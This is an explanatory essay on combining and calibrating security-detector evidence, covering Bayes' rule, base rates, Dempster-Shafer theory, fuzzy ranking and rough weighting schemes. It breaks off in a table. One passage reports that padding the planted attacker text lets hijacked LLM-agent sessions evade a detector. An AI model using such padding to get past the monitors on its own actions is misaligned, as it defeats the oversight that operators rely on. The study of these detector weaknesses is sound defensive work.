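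Good describes a result of Turing's that can catch this kind of mistake. The average likelihood ratio in favour of a wrong hypothesis is exactly 1. For harmless packages, the wrong hypothesis is "bad". A fires on 2% of them, with a ratio of 30, and stays silent on 98%, with a ratio of 0.41, so the average is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. If an author gives A's alarm a ratio of 30 but ignores its silence, the second ratio becomes 1 and the average rises to 1.58. With ten independent checks like that, the average would be nearly 100. Adding checks would therefore make harmless packages look more suspicious overall.

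Ignoring silence is a smaller error for narrow checks. If a rule catches 1% of bad packages and almost never fires on harmless ones, its silence has a ratio of about 0.99. But if a hundred independent rules like this are all silent, their combined ratio is about 0.37, which is stronger evidence than the silence of A. A check that crashed or couldn't read the file doesn't count as silent. Its ratio is 1, so the pipeline has to record "did not run" separately from "found nothing".

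### Axelsson's calculation

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the best-known application of Bayes' rule to security alarms. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagines a site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who has other duties. The site logs a million audit records a day. Attackers attempt two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate of intrusion records is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

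Suppose a detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Its likelihood ratio is 100,000, and multiplying that by prior odds of about 2 to 100,000 gives posterior odds of 2 to 1, so about 66% of alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the odds fall to 1.4 to 1, and 58% of alarms are real. If the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. The false positive rate matters much more because it can vary by factors of a thousand, whereas going from 70% to perfect detection improves the odds by less than 50%.

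To estimate the workload, Axelsson also treats every ten records as one event, which gives the site 100,000 events a day. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 then means one false alarm a day, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100. No experiments had measured how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for this site, though a few came close to the target.

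At such a site, 99.998% of records are harmless, so a record that raises no alarm is nearly always harmless, whatever the detector. Even a detector that never fires classifies 99.998% of records correctly. High accuracy on ordinary traffic therefore doesn't show that a detector is good.

The newest kind of detector has the same problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested programs that check an AI agent's recorded actions for signs that an attacker has taken it over. One has a respectable AUROC of 0.879. It catches 77% of attacks but also flags 19% of harmless sessions, so its likelihood ratio is only about 4. If 2% of sessions are attacks, 7.6% of its alarms are real, and if 0.1% are attacks, 0.4% of its alarms are real. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks made up 16% to 86% of the mixed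 test sets, and none of the evaluations varied the proportion of attacks.

The likelihood ratio of 4 depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. The detector fires on 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but on 39% of those the benchmark includes as hard cases. At a 2% attack rate, precision is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard. The ratio may therefore be much lower for a registry full of legitimate administration tools than the one the detector's author measured.

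### Which attacks count?

Axelsson admitted that the probabilities in the calculation were subjective and called for measurements. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later reported measurements from a US supercomputing centre, where the network monitor raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, ranging from 24,000 to 134,000 a day. Only 0.01% were connected with a successful attack. At least another 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% correctly detected activity that had a legitimate explanation.

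If "bad" means a successful attack, the precision of these alerts is 0.01%. If failed attempts count too, as they do for Axelsson, it is at least 27%. The centre recorded only 11 successful attacks in the period, so two *successful* intrusions a day would be a wild overestimate, while two attempts would be far too few. Axelsson's pessimism about false alarms holds up well for a team that is looking for successful attacks. One assumption has aged, though. Since 2020 the centre has handled some alerts by blocking the address automatically, so not every alert costs a person's time. (The network alerts couldn't detect 4 of the 11 attacks at all, a failure that better precision wouldn't fix.)

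### What is one item?

Axelsson calls the choice of ten records as the unit "skirting" the issue, and that choice affects every number in the calculation. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, repeated the exercise with single network packets. A network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day gets about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37% of them raise a false alarm, the site gets 443,000 false alarms an hour and, at 12 alerts per analyst per hour, needs almost 37,000 analysts on duty. Erbacher uses this example to demonstrate scale, and notes that analysing whole sessions is less of a problem. The result also depends heavily on treating every packet as a separate case for a human to review, since one noisy file transfer could account for thousands of those alarms.

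Grouping by machine doesn't solve the problem by itself, even though attacked machines are much less rare than attack records. Suppose Axelsson's site has 50 machines, each producing 2,000 events a day, and the two intrusions hit different machines. The base rate rises from 2 in 100,000 events to 2 in 50 machines, but each clean machine now has 2,000 chances a day to raise a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per event, about 2% of the 48 clean machines, or roughly one machine, raise at least one false alarm each day. Precision is 68%, practically what it was before. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, 86% of clean machines raise at least one each day. The officer has about 43 machines to check instead of 102 separate alarms, but the flag barely distinguishes attacked machines from clean ones.

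That calculation assumes false alarms are spread at random over the machines. In real networks they often cluster, as when one misconfigured program sets off the same rule all day, and then grouping saves a lot of work. Grouping also lets the pipeline use the combination of alarms on a machine. Uetz and colleagues compared two ways of scoring an alert by the other alerts nearby, mostly on the same host within about an hour. Counting all the alerts gave a mean AUROC of 0.72 over eight datasets, no better than the severity levels chosen by the rule authors. Counting how many different rules had fired gave 0.87.

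Bayes' rule suggests that this is because the hundredth firing of one detection rule is hardly independent of the first 99, whereas alarms from different rules can come closer to being separate evidence. Counting distinct rules is a crude way of adding up weights of evidence that gives every rule the same weight. In an attack that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, one compromised database server raised 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 came from the same kind of login attempt. The other 31 were of five kinds, including password guessing and network scans, and they add more evidence of an attack than another thousand login alerts would.

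The best way to group alerts isn't obvious in advance. If an intruder moves between machines with one stolen account, grouping alerts by user produces a single case, while grouping them by machine produces several weaker ones. Uetz and colleagues couldn't test grouping by user because most of their alerts had no username. For network alerts, grouping by source address worked better on one dataset and grouping by destination address worked better on another. Results also depended on the time window, and the best ones used alerts from both before and after the one under review. When the two counting methods could use only earlier alerts, as in a system that must decide immediately, their mean AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.70.

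Precision figures can't be compared if they count correct alarms differently. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) re-examined ThreaTrace, a detector that works on a graph of the processes, files and connections on a machine. In one test, ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms, and 7 of them were on nodes that its own list of targets marks as part of the attack, a precision of 0.7%. The scoring method that comes with ThreaTrace gives credit for attack nodes within two steps of an alarm, which puts precision at 93.8% for the same alarms. The base rate also depends on the list of targets. ThreaTrace's list marks 12,852 nodes as bad, while another research group's list for the same data marks 46, so the base rate differs by a factor of about 280 before any detector runs.

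### Moving a probability to a new base rate

People who train a model to recognise malware often give it equal numbers of bad and harmless items, because a realistic sample would contain almost no malware. The model then learns probabilities for a world in which half of everything is bad. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the standard correction. For two classes it is

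new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

Suppose the model gives a package a 99% probability of being bad, which is odds of 99 to 1. The old prior odds were 1 to 1, and at a registry with 1 bad package in 1,000 the new prior odds are 1 to 999. The corrected odds are 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%. With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

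On the deciban scale, this subtracts 30 from every score. That doesn't change the order of the packages or the AUROC, so you can't detect a missing correction from the ranking alone, but you will notice it if you block every package with a probability above 90%.

### Estimating the base rate

The most direct way to estimate the base rate is to pick items at random and have people examine them thoroughly. The sample has to include items that no check flagged. *MalGuard*'s count from PyPI was only a minimum because it left such items out, and in the running example, reviewing every flagged package would still miss 12 of the 100 bad ones.

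When attacks are rare, a random audit has to cover many packages. If 1 package in 1,000 is bad, an audit of 1,000 packages has a 37% chance of finding none. If an audit of 3,000 packages finds none, the registry can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Reviewers also have to be extremely accurate, because wrongly condemning 1 harmless package in 1,000 would double the estimate. This is the same problem Axelsson described, but with reviewers making the errors instead of a detector.

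Reviewers can sample more efficiently by checking a larger share of flagged packages and then weighting each group by its true size. About 16,000 of the 100,000 packages set off at least one detector, and they include 88 of the bad ones. The estimate is still unreliable for the 83,718 packages that set off no detector. If reviewers examine 500 of them, each represents about 167 packages, so finding one bad package would add about 167 to the estimate, which is more than the actual number of bad packages in the registry.

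Another method works backwards from the share of items a detector flags. That share is a mixture of true and false alarms, so

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

A flags 2.058% of packages. Subtracting its assumed false positive rate of 2% and dividing by 58% gives the correct base rate, 0.1%. But if A's real false positive rate at this registry is 2.1%, it flags 2.158% of packages, and still subtracting 2% gives a base rate of 0.27%, nearly three times the true rate. When attacks are rare, almost everything a detector flags is a false alarm, so a tiny error in the false positive rate can greatly distort the base rate estimate.

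Saerens and colleagues estimate the base rate from the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions. They start with the training data's base rate as their estimate and adjust every item's probability to match it. The average of the adjusted probabilities becomes the next estimate, and the two steps repeat until the estimate stops changing. In the running example, the estimate starts at 50%, falls to 20%, then 8%, then 4%, and eventually settles at the true 0.1% because the example's likelihood ratios are exactly right.

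Saerens and colleagues tested a method for estimating the share of each class in new data. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of two classes of artificial data, then tested them on sets with other proportions. When the true share of one class was 20%, the method estimated 21.4%. When it was 10%, the lowest they tried, the method estimated 14.7%, while a method based on yes-or-no decisions estimated 18.1%. Correcting the networks' probabilities with the estimated shares still raised accuracy in the 10% case from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true share.

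Those results are good for shares of that size, but they are little reassurance when the share is 1 in 1,000. Overestimating it by one percentage point would give eleven times the true share. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) stresses that the method needs a fully calibrated and reasonably accurate model, and notes that later work rarely mentions the second requirement. A registry with rare attacks should probably rely more on a weighted audit and use the iterative method mainly to detect large changes.

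Since the base rate will stay uncertain, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. By Bayes' rule, that falls to about 8% if only 0.1% of interactions are attacks. The paper also suggests checking only at high-stakes decisions, such as a large transfer, because attacks may make up a bigger share of those. Unlike grouping by machine, this improves the odds that an intervention is justified, as long as the false positive rate doesn't rise with the base rate.

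### When the attacks change

The base-rate correction assumes that only the proportions of bad and harmless items have changed. For the likelihood ratios to still hold, both kinds of item must look the way they did before. Attackers have a strong incentive to break that assumption. In the US military tests that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarms didn't rise to match, but Axelsson suspected this was because the organisers had changed the attacks and not the harmless traffic.

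A change in the mix of attacks can change a detector's likelihood ratio. Suppose half of the registry's bad packages are password stealers, of which A catches 90%, and half are cryptocurrency miners, of which it catches 30%. That averages to the 60% in the running example. If miners grow to nine-tenths of the malware, A's detection rate drops to 36% and its likelihood ratio from 30 to 18, even if the base rate stays at 1 in 1,000. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* addresses this case by dividing each class into unknown subclasses and estimating the new share of each from unlabelled data. The method assumes that all changes are shifts between existing subclasses, so it can't account for a new kind of attack.

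Abbasi and colleagues tested the detector with a likelihood ratio of 4 after adding 1,200 characters of padding to the text that the attacker had planted in each hijacked session. Its detection rate fell from 77% to 3%, while its false positive rate on the untouched harmless sessions stayed at 19%. An alarm then had a likelihood ratio of about 0.17, so it was evidence that a session was harmless. They didn't test whether the padded attacks would still have worked on the agent, so the result shows that padding can lower the detector's scores, but not that a working attack can evade it this way.

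On a second benchmark with different tools and attacks, a version of the detector flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The likelihood ratio of an alarm was therefore about 1, so the probability of a hijack after an alarm is about the same as the base rate, and correcting the prior cannot make the alarm informative. The overall proportion of flagged sessions would not have revealed this failure, because a detector that does find attacks could also flag 22% of sessions. Someone has to check a fresh sample of both hijacked and harmless sessions.

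## Do belief functions and fuzzy scores handle ignorance and conflict better?

Bayes' rule needs a detection rate, a false positive rate and a base rate, and the person writing a check often knows none of them. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976, still lets that person state how strongly an alarm supports "bad" and leave the rest of the belief undecided.

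### Mass, belief and plausibility

Ordinary probability has no separate value for "don't know", so a 10% chance of an attack implies a 90% chance of no attack. In *Prioritizing Intrusion Analysis Using Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zomlot, Sundaramurthy and colleagues (2011) find this an odd conclusion to draw from an alarm. They would put 0.1 on "attack", nothing on "no attack" and 0.9 on "don't know". A Bayesian would reply that the alarm raised the probability to 10% from something lower. Zomlot and colleagues accept that but consider the starting probability hard or impossible to obtain.

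A *mass* function spreads a total of 1 over sets of possible answers. For a package, the sets are {bad}, {harmless} and {bad, harmless}, and mass on the last one is uncommitted. The *belief* in an answer is the mass on that answer alone. Its *plausibility* is all the mass that doesn't contradict it, which equals 1 minus the belief in the opposite. If detector A fires and puts 0.6 on "bad", leaving 0.4 uncommitted, the belief in "bad" is 0.6 and its plausibility is 1. The belief in "harmless" is 0 and its plausibility is 0.4.

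Sets are more useful when there are more than two answers. In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Gordon and Shortliffe proposed replacing MYCIN's certainty factors with the theory. In their example, a smear showing gram-negative bacteria supports that whole group without favouring any one species. A check that detects a package reading saved passwords could similarly support "some kind of credential theft" without specifying which kind.

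### Dempster's rule

To combine two detectors, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from the first by each mass from the second and gives the product to the answers the two sets share. If they share none, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the total conflict, K, and scales up the rest:

m(S) = [sum of m1(X) × m2(Y) over all pairs whose overlap is exactly S] / (1 − K).

Suppose A puts 0.6 on "bad", while a reputation service puts 0.7 on "harmless" because the publisher has a good record.

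| | Reputation: harmless (0.7) | Reputation: undecided (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: bad (0.6)** | conflict, 0.42 | bad, 0.18 |
| **A: undecided (0.4)** | harmless, 0.28 | undecided, 0.12 |

Dividing by 1 − 0.42 gives 0.31 for "bad", 0.48 for "harmless" and 0.21 undecided. The belief in "bad" is therefore 0.31 and its plausibility is 0.52.

MYCIN's formula would reduce the same evidence to a single factor of −0.25. The difference matters most when the two sides are equally strong. With 0.6 on each side, MYCIN's factor is 0, the same as for no evidence, while Dempster's rule gives 0.375 to each answer and leaves 0.25 undecided. Gordon and Shortliffe prefer the second result. Most people running a review queue would too, because a package with strong evidence both ways deserves more attention than an unflagged one.

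Most security checks only ever support "bad", though, so there is no conflict to handle. If A, B and C all fire, Dempster's rule assigns the noisy-OR score of 0.88 to "bad" and leaves 0.12 undecided. Gordon and Shortliffe show that the two formulas always agree in this case, a result they trace to Jakob Bernoulli in 1713. Dempster's rule adds only a plausibility of 1. The correct figure is still 55%, which is outside the range of 88% to 100% that the belief and plausibility seem to give. Leaving the remainder undecided doesn't correct the hand-set scores.

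### Zadeh's counterexample

In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, criticized the step that discards the conflict. R Project's *Zadeh Example* gives the usual numbers for his example. One doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. They overlap only on the tumour, where the product of their masses is 0.0001, so the conflict K is 0.9999. Dividing that product by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, gives a belief of 1 in a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows that the answer stays at 1 however small the two tumour masses are, as long as neither is zero.

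One reply is that the inputs are at fault. The first doctor gave concussion exactly 0 and left nothing undecided, which amounts to ruling it out, and the second did the same to meningitis. If both are right, only the tumour remains. Combining the two sets of probabilities by Bayes' rule with equal priors gives the same answer. R Project credits Rolf Haenni with the argument that the modelling is at fault, and offers a model in which each doctor considered only two diseases and either doctor may be right. The odds are then about 50 to 1 against a tumour. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original one open. That's fair, but I think Haenni's argument is the useful one for people who write detectors, who should give zero only to answers the detector can rule out.

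This is an easy mistake to make in security. Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, describe a second counterexample that is easy to adapt to malware. Suppose a tool trained only on malware divides all its mass between "password stealer" and "password stealer or miner". A second tool puts 0.9 on "harmless" and leaves 0.1 undecided. Dempster's rule returns the first tool's masses unchanged, because that tool put no mass on any set that includes "harmless".

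Another reply is *discounting*, which multiplies a source's masses by its reliability and moves the remainder to "undecided". If each doctor in Zadeh's example is 99% reliable, the belief in a tumour falls from 100% to 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion get 49% each. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013) criticizes this sensitivity to small discounts. It also objects that the theory requires us to judge reliability as if we hadn't seen the reports, whereas a sensible person who hears two experts contradict each other starts to doubt at least one of them. For a pipeline, judging reliability without regard to the reports is easier to defend, because someone who chooses discounts after seeing the conflict can get almost any answer.

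*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) describes a rule that moves the conflict to "undecided", so combining A and the reputation service would give 0.18 for "bad", 0.28 for "harmless" and 0.54 for "undecided". Philippe Smets proposed recording the conflict separately, which *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains as allowing for an answer that isn't on the list. A package has to be either bad or harmless, but a recorded conflict of 0.42 would still be a good reason to ask a person to check it.

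Dezert and colleagues tested Dempster's rule with an electric circuit. They represented each doctor by currents through three lamps, using masses of 0.9 and 0.1, and then switched on both halves of the circuit together. The combined currents were in the proportions 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which is a plain average, and they concluded that Dempster's rule is inconsistent with nature. But the circuit gives an average because it was built to add the currents, and I don't see why evidence should combine the same way.

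Zadeh later proposed a test for whether to combine sources at all. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) treat each source as a column in a table of individual cases. They allow the combination only if the columns could be filled in without contradicting each other in any row. The two doctors fail this test, and so do A and the reputation service. If one column is "bad" in 60% of rows and the other is "harmless" in 70%, they must contradict each other in at least 30%.

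### Overlapping evidence and the base rate

Dempster's rule multiplies masses, so it requires distinct bodies of evidence. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, notes that this condition often fails in practice. Denœux's alternative, the *cautious rule*, gives no extra credit when a source is combined with a copy of itself. For detectors that only support "bad", it amounts to taking the maximum of their scores, which is 0.6 for A, B and C. The operator still has to choose between the maximum and noisy-OR, which requires knowing how much the detectors overlap.

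Dempster's rule also has no separate place for a base rate. An operator can enter one as another piece of evidence, with 0.001 on "bad" and 0.999 on "harmless". Combining this with the 0.88 from the three alarms gives a probability of 0.8%. To get the correct 55%, the operator would have to set the detectors' masses to 0.97, 0.90 and 0.75. These are the certainty factors that Heckerman's definition gives for the measured likelihood ratios, so Dempster's rule then does the same calculation as Bayes' rule.

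Belief functions can hide uncertainty about the base rate. Suppose the operator knows only that the base rate lies between 0.05% and 0.2%, and so assigns a mass of 0.0005 to "bad", 0.998 to "harmless" and 0.0015 to "undecided". With three alarms and the measured likelihood ratios, Bayes' rule gives a 38% probability of "bad" at the low end of that range and 71% at the high end. Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility that both round to 71%, because the alarms convert nearly all the undecided mass into support for "bad".

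Detectors that report probabilities with the base rate already included cause a different problem. Dezert and colleagues warn that Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule disagree when the prior is informative. An alarm from A alone means a 2.9% chance that a package is bad, and one from B alone means 1%. If each detector puts the rest of its mass on "harmless", Dempster's rule combines the two into 0.03%, which is lower than the base rate because the rule counts the rarity of bad packages twice. The correct figure for the two alarms, before considering C, is 23%.

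Audun Jøsang's subjective logic does include the base rate as a separate term. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, plus a base rate, and the resulting probability is belief + base rate × uncertainty. For our three alarms that is 0.88 + 0.001 × 0.12, which is still about 0.88. The base rate only affects how the uncertain part is divided, so it can't correct a belief that was too high to begin with. Opinions make more sense when they come from counts, but that takes labelled cases. In the usual conversion, 3 real alarms and 7 false ones give a belief of 3/12, a disbelief of 7/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12, and the uncertainty shrinks as more cases come in.

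### Two tests on intrusion alerts

*Alert Confidence Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems with Extended Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yu and Frincke, 2005) combined alerts from two parts of a simulated network, the outer zone facing the internet and the inside. The data were recordings of staged denial-of-service attacks prepared for DARPA, the US military research agency. The analyser at each site found 12 of the 16 observable attacks (75%). Combining their alerts with Dempster's rule lowered detection to 9 attacks (56.3%). A version with trained weights found 15 (93.8%), with no false alarms.

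The plain rule did badly because Yu and Frincke left no belief uncommitted. If an analyser gave an attack 0.02, they assigned the other 0.98 to "no attack". In their example, a poor observer reports 0.02 and a good one reports 0.7, and the combined value for an attack is 0.05. If they had left each observer's remainder uncommitted, Dempster's rule would have given 0.71. With their assignment, only the 9 alerts that both sites reported remained.

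Their solution raises each source's masses to a power, with a lower power for less trustworthy sources. Giving the poor observer a power of 0.2 changes the 0.05 to 0.52. With only two possible answers and no mass left undecided, this is the same as multiplying each source's log-odds by a weight and adding them up, so the improvement is evidence for fitting weights to data rather than for belief functions. The improvement was also small. Accepting every alert from either site would have found the same 15 attacks with 3 false alarms, so the weights only removed those 3.

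Zomlot and colleagues used the undecided option as the theory intends. The rule documentation for Snort, an open-source intrusion detector, describes how likely each alert is to indicate an attack. They converted "unlikely", "possible", "likely" and "probable" to 0.01, 0.33, 0.66 and 0.99, and assigned the rest of each alert's belief to "don't know". Because they assigned no belief to "no attack", their alerts never conflict, and the standard rule reduces to noisy-OR.

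They added a correction for overlap. When two findings depend on some of the same Snort rules, the formula reduces the credit for the second. In one example, findings of 0.68 and 0.6 rest mostly on the same rule. Noisy-OR would give 0.87, but the corrected result is 0.68. They ignored missing alerts, because a missing alert may only mean that the rules can't detect that kind of attack.

The ranking beat the individual rule scores, the highest score in each group of linked alerts, and the standard Dempster's rule on DARPA's 1998 and 1999 recordings. Alerts with a belief above about 0.9 made up 40% of the total and included 80% of the true ones, so an alert in that group was twice as likely to be true as the average alert, which is a useful but modest improvement. An administrator who tried the system on a university department's network found the numbers hard to interpret but the ranking helpful,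 although most of the cases investigated were false alarms or inconclusive.

Neither study compared belief functions with a Bayesian method or an independently designed learned method on the same alerts. Zomlot and colleagues rejected Bayesian methods for lack of priors and left a comparison with likelihood-ratio fusion for later. In *Handling Uncertainty in Intrusion Analysis*, Zomlot later added semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled alerts and many unlabelled ones, to account for each organisation's circumstances. The two studies support correcting for overlap and weighting sources by quality, but a Bayesian model can do both.

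### Fuzzy ranking

Moran (2026), in *Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models*, represents each alert as a bell curve over severity. The centre c is the severity on the ten-point CVSS scale, reduced for less important machines. The spread σ is the uncertainty about that severity, from 10% of c for familiar attacks to 50% for new ones. The height h is the detector's confidence in the alert, capped by its past performance on that type of attack. The ranking score is

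R = c + κ × σ × log10(h),

where κ is the organisation's aversion to unreliable alerts, normally 1. Since h is at most 1, the logarithm is never positive, and low confidence can only lower the score.

Low confidence doesn't lower the score by much. A tenfold drop in confidence lowers the score by σ points, which is a tenth of the severity for a familiar attack. An alert with severity 7 and 1% confidence scores 5.6, so it outranks a nearly certain alert with severity 5.5. If those confidences were true probabilities, the expected harm from the second alert would be almost eighty times greater.

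Moran tested the formula on CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of labelled network traffic, including a test with a deliberately weakened detector. Rankings scored higher for placing severe true attacks near the top, up to 1 for a perfect order. For the first 100 alerts, the fuzzy ranking scored 0.9963, an equal-weight sum of severity and confidence scored 0.8215, and confidence alone scored 0.0040, but severity alone scored 1.0000. The measure calculates each true attack's importance from the same severity figure that the rankings use, so it favours methods that stay close to severity.

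Three further tests kept the alerts fixed and distorted the detector's confidences. The table shows the change in each method's ranking score.

| Ranking method | Confidences × 1.15, at most 1 | Confidences × 0.85 | Random noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Confidence only | −0.13% | 0.00% | −2.93% |
| Weighted sum | −1.53% | 0.00% | −0.71% |
| Fuzzy ranking | 0.00% | 0.00% | +1.92% |

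The fuzzy ranking holds up, which Moran takes as evidence of robustness, but severity alone holds up perfectly because it never uses the confidences. The improvement under noise is also suspicious. Random noise contains no information about attacks, so the improvement probably comes from chance or from the way the measure rewards severity.

None of these tests can check calibration. Multiplying by 0.85 turns a correct 90% into 76.5%, yet the middle column shows no change in any method's score.

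## How well do hand-set scores work when nothing is fitted?

We can expect hand-set scores to rank items fairly well, even when they are far off as probabilities. Psychologists found a general reason for this in the 1970s, when they compared how well people and simple formulas predicted things like students' grades.

### Dawes's rough weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, studied formulas that multiply several measurements by weights and add the results. A *proper* linear model uses the weights that best fit past outcomes, usually found by regression. An *improper* one gets its weights some other way, for example from an expert's intuition or by weighting every measurement equally.

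The table shows how strongly different predictions correlated with the outcomes, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one.

| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
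| Faculty ratings of 111 students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Only the sizes of the weights were random. Each measurement still counted in the right direction, so a better test score always raised the predicted grade. These random weights predicted better than the average judge, and equal weights did better still.

Fitted weights beat equal ones only for the patients, where the regression had 861 cases to fit 11 weights. Dawes estimates that fitting needs 15 to 20 cases per measurement before it improves on equal weights. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) states more generally that equal weights can predict better when the errors in estimating the weights are larger than the real differences in importance. For a registry with 100 checks, Dawes's rule of thumb means 1,500 to 2,000 labelled packages. If 1 package in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of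 that size contains only about two bad ones.

Dawes attributes this to experts being good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings were practically unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors recorded did predict survival. If people who write detection rules are similar, most of their expertise is in the patterns they choose and relatively little is in the scores they assign.

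One condition for this result is that each measurement points in a known direction, whatever the others show. A check that fires should always make an item more suspicious. The agent-hijacking detector didn't meet this condition, because it fired less often on padded attacks than on harmless sessions.

The measurements also have to be on comparable scales. Dawes divided each one by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies, and called equal weighting without this step "nonsensical". For a check that fires on a share p of packages, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A rare check varies little, so dividing by its standard deviation makes each firing count for more. Detectors A, B and C would be worth 7.0, 4.6 and 3.3 points. Dawes's equal weights therefore give rarer checks more points, unlike a flat 5 points for every rule.

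Hand-set scores also work better when the measurements tend to rise and fall together, because then most sensible weightings produce similar totals. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum". *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* gives a lower limit on the correlation between an equal-weight average and any other weighted average of the same inputs. The limit is 0.82 for ten inputs that all correlate at 0.8 with one another, but only 0.1 for ten unrelated inputs. Security checks may be closer to unrelated inputs, since about four in five of the skills flagged by ClawHub's three scanners were flagged by only one of them.

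The running example has a very flat maximum when measured by AUROC. Counting how many of A, B and C fire scores 0.90, and the best possible ranking scores 0.91. The gap is much larger if reviewers can handle only 100 false alarms per 100,000 packages. The best ranking then finds 30 of the 100 bad packages, while counting finds about 16, because it ranks alarms from A and B equally with alarms from B and C, even though those from B and C are far more often false. Noisy-OR also finds 30, because it ranks the combinations correctly here.

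Critics objected that correlations ignore the consequences of mistakes. Dawes replied that most such decisions are comparative: a graduate school with a fixed number of places wants the best applicants, so it needs a good ranking. His argument is reasonable for a review queue, where staff open as many cases as they have time for. It doesn't apply to automatic blocking, because the top-ranked package is harmless on a day without malware.

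### How precise did MYCIN's numbers have to be?

In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN's conclusions depended on the exact values of its certainty factors. They rounded every rule's factor to a coarser scale and reran the ten cases from the program's formal meningitis evaluation. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports the results.

| Positive values left after rounding | Cases with different organisms (of 10) | Cases with different treatment (of 10) |
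|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 … 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4 … 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 9 | 3 |

Most of MYCIN's uncertain rules had factors near 0.8 or 0.2, which round to 1 and 0 on the scale in the last row. Rounding therefore made a large part of its knowledge either certain or worthless, yet seven of the ten patients would still have received the same drugs.

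The list of organisms is probably the better comparison for a registry, because a registry has no equivalent of a drug that covers several organisms. That list changed in half the cases when only four values were left. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were also short, so errors had little chance to compound.

Rounding is also a mild error, because it moves a factor by at most half a step and never puts a weaker rule above a stronger one. An author who writes down severity when the formula needs confidence can move a factor much further and put rules in the wrong order. The test is good evidence that choosing between 0.6 and 0.65 isn't worth arguing over, but it provides little evidence about numbers that are wrong by a lot.

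Small differences can still matter near the 0.2 cutoff, as with Yu's small clues. Clancey had found earlier that certainty factors above the cutoff could change by as much as 0.2 without affecting MYCIN's performance, as long as they stayed above it.

### Five simple ideas on eight alert datasets

Security teams use a version of rough weights in *risk-based alerting*, which Splunk and its users popularised. The system adds up the risk scores of alerts about the same user or machine and refers them to an analyst only when the total is high enough. Some companies report large benefits, including one with 80% fewer alerts, but these reports don't show which part of the method helped.

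Uetz and colleagues provided the first systematic test in September 2026. They ranked every alert by its score instead of setting a threshold, so that analysts could start at the top and stop when they ran out of time. They tested five ideas about which alerts deserve attention, none of which needs labelled examples.

| Idea: an alert matters more if… | Mean AUROC | Lowest AUROC on any dataset | Average weight in the combined score |
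|---|---|---|---|
| the rule's author gave it a high severity | 0.72 | 0.50 | 12% |
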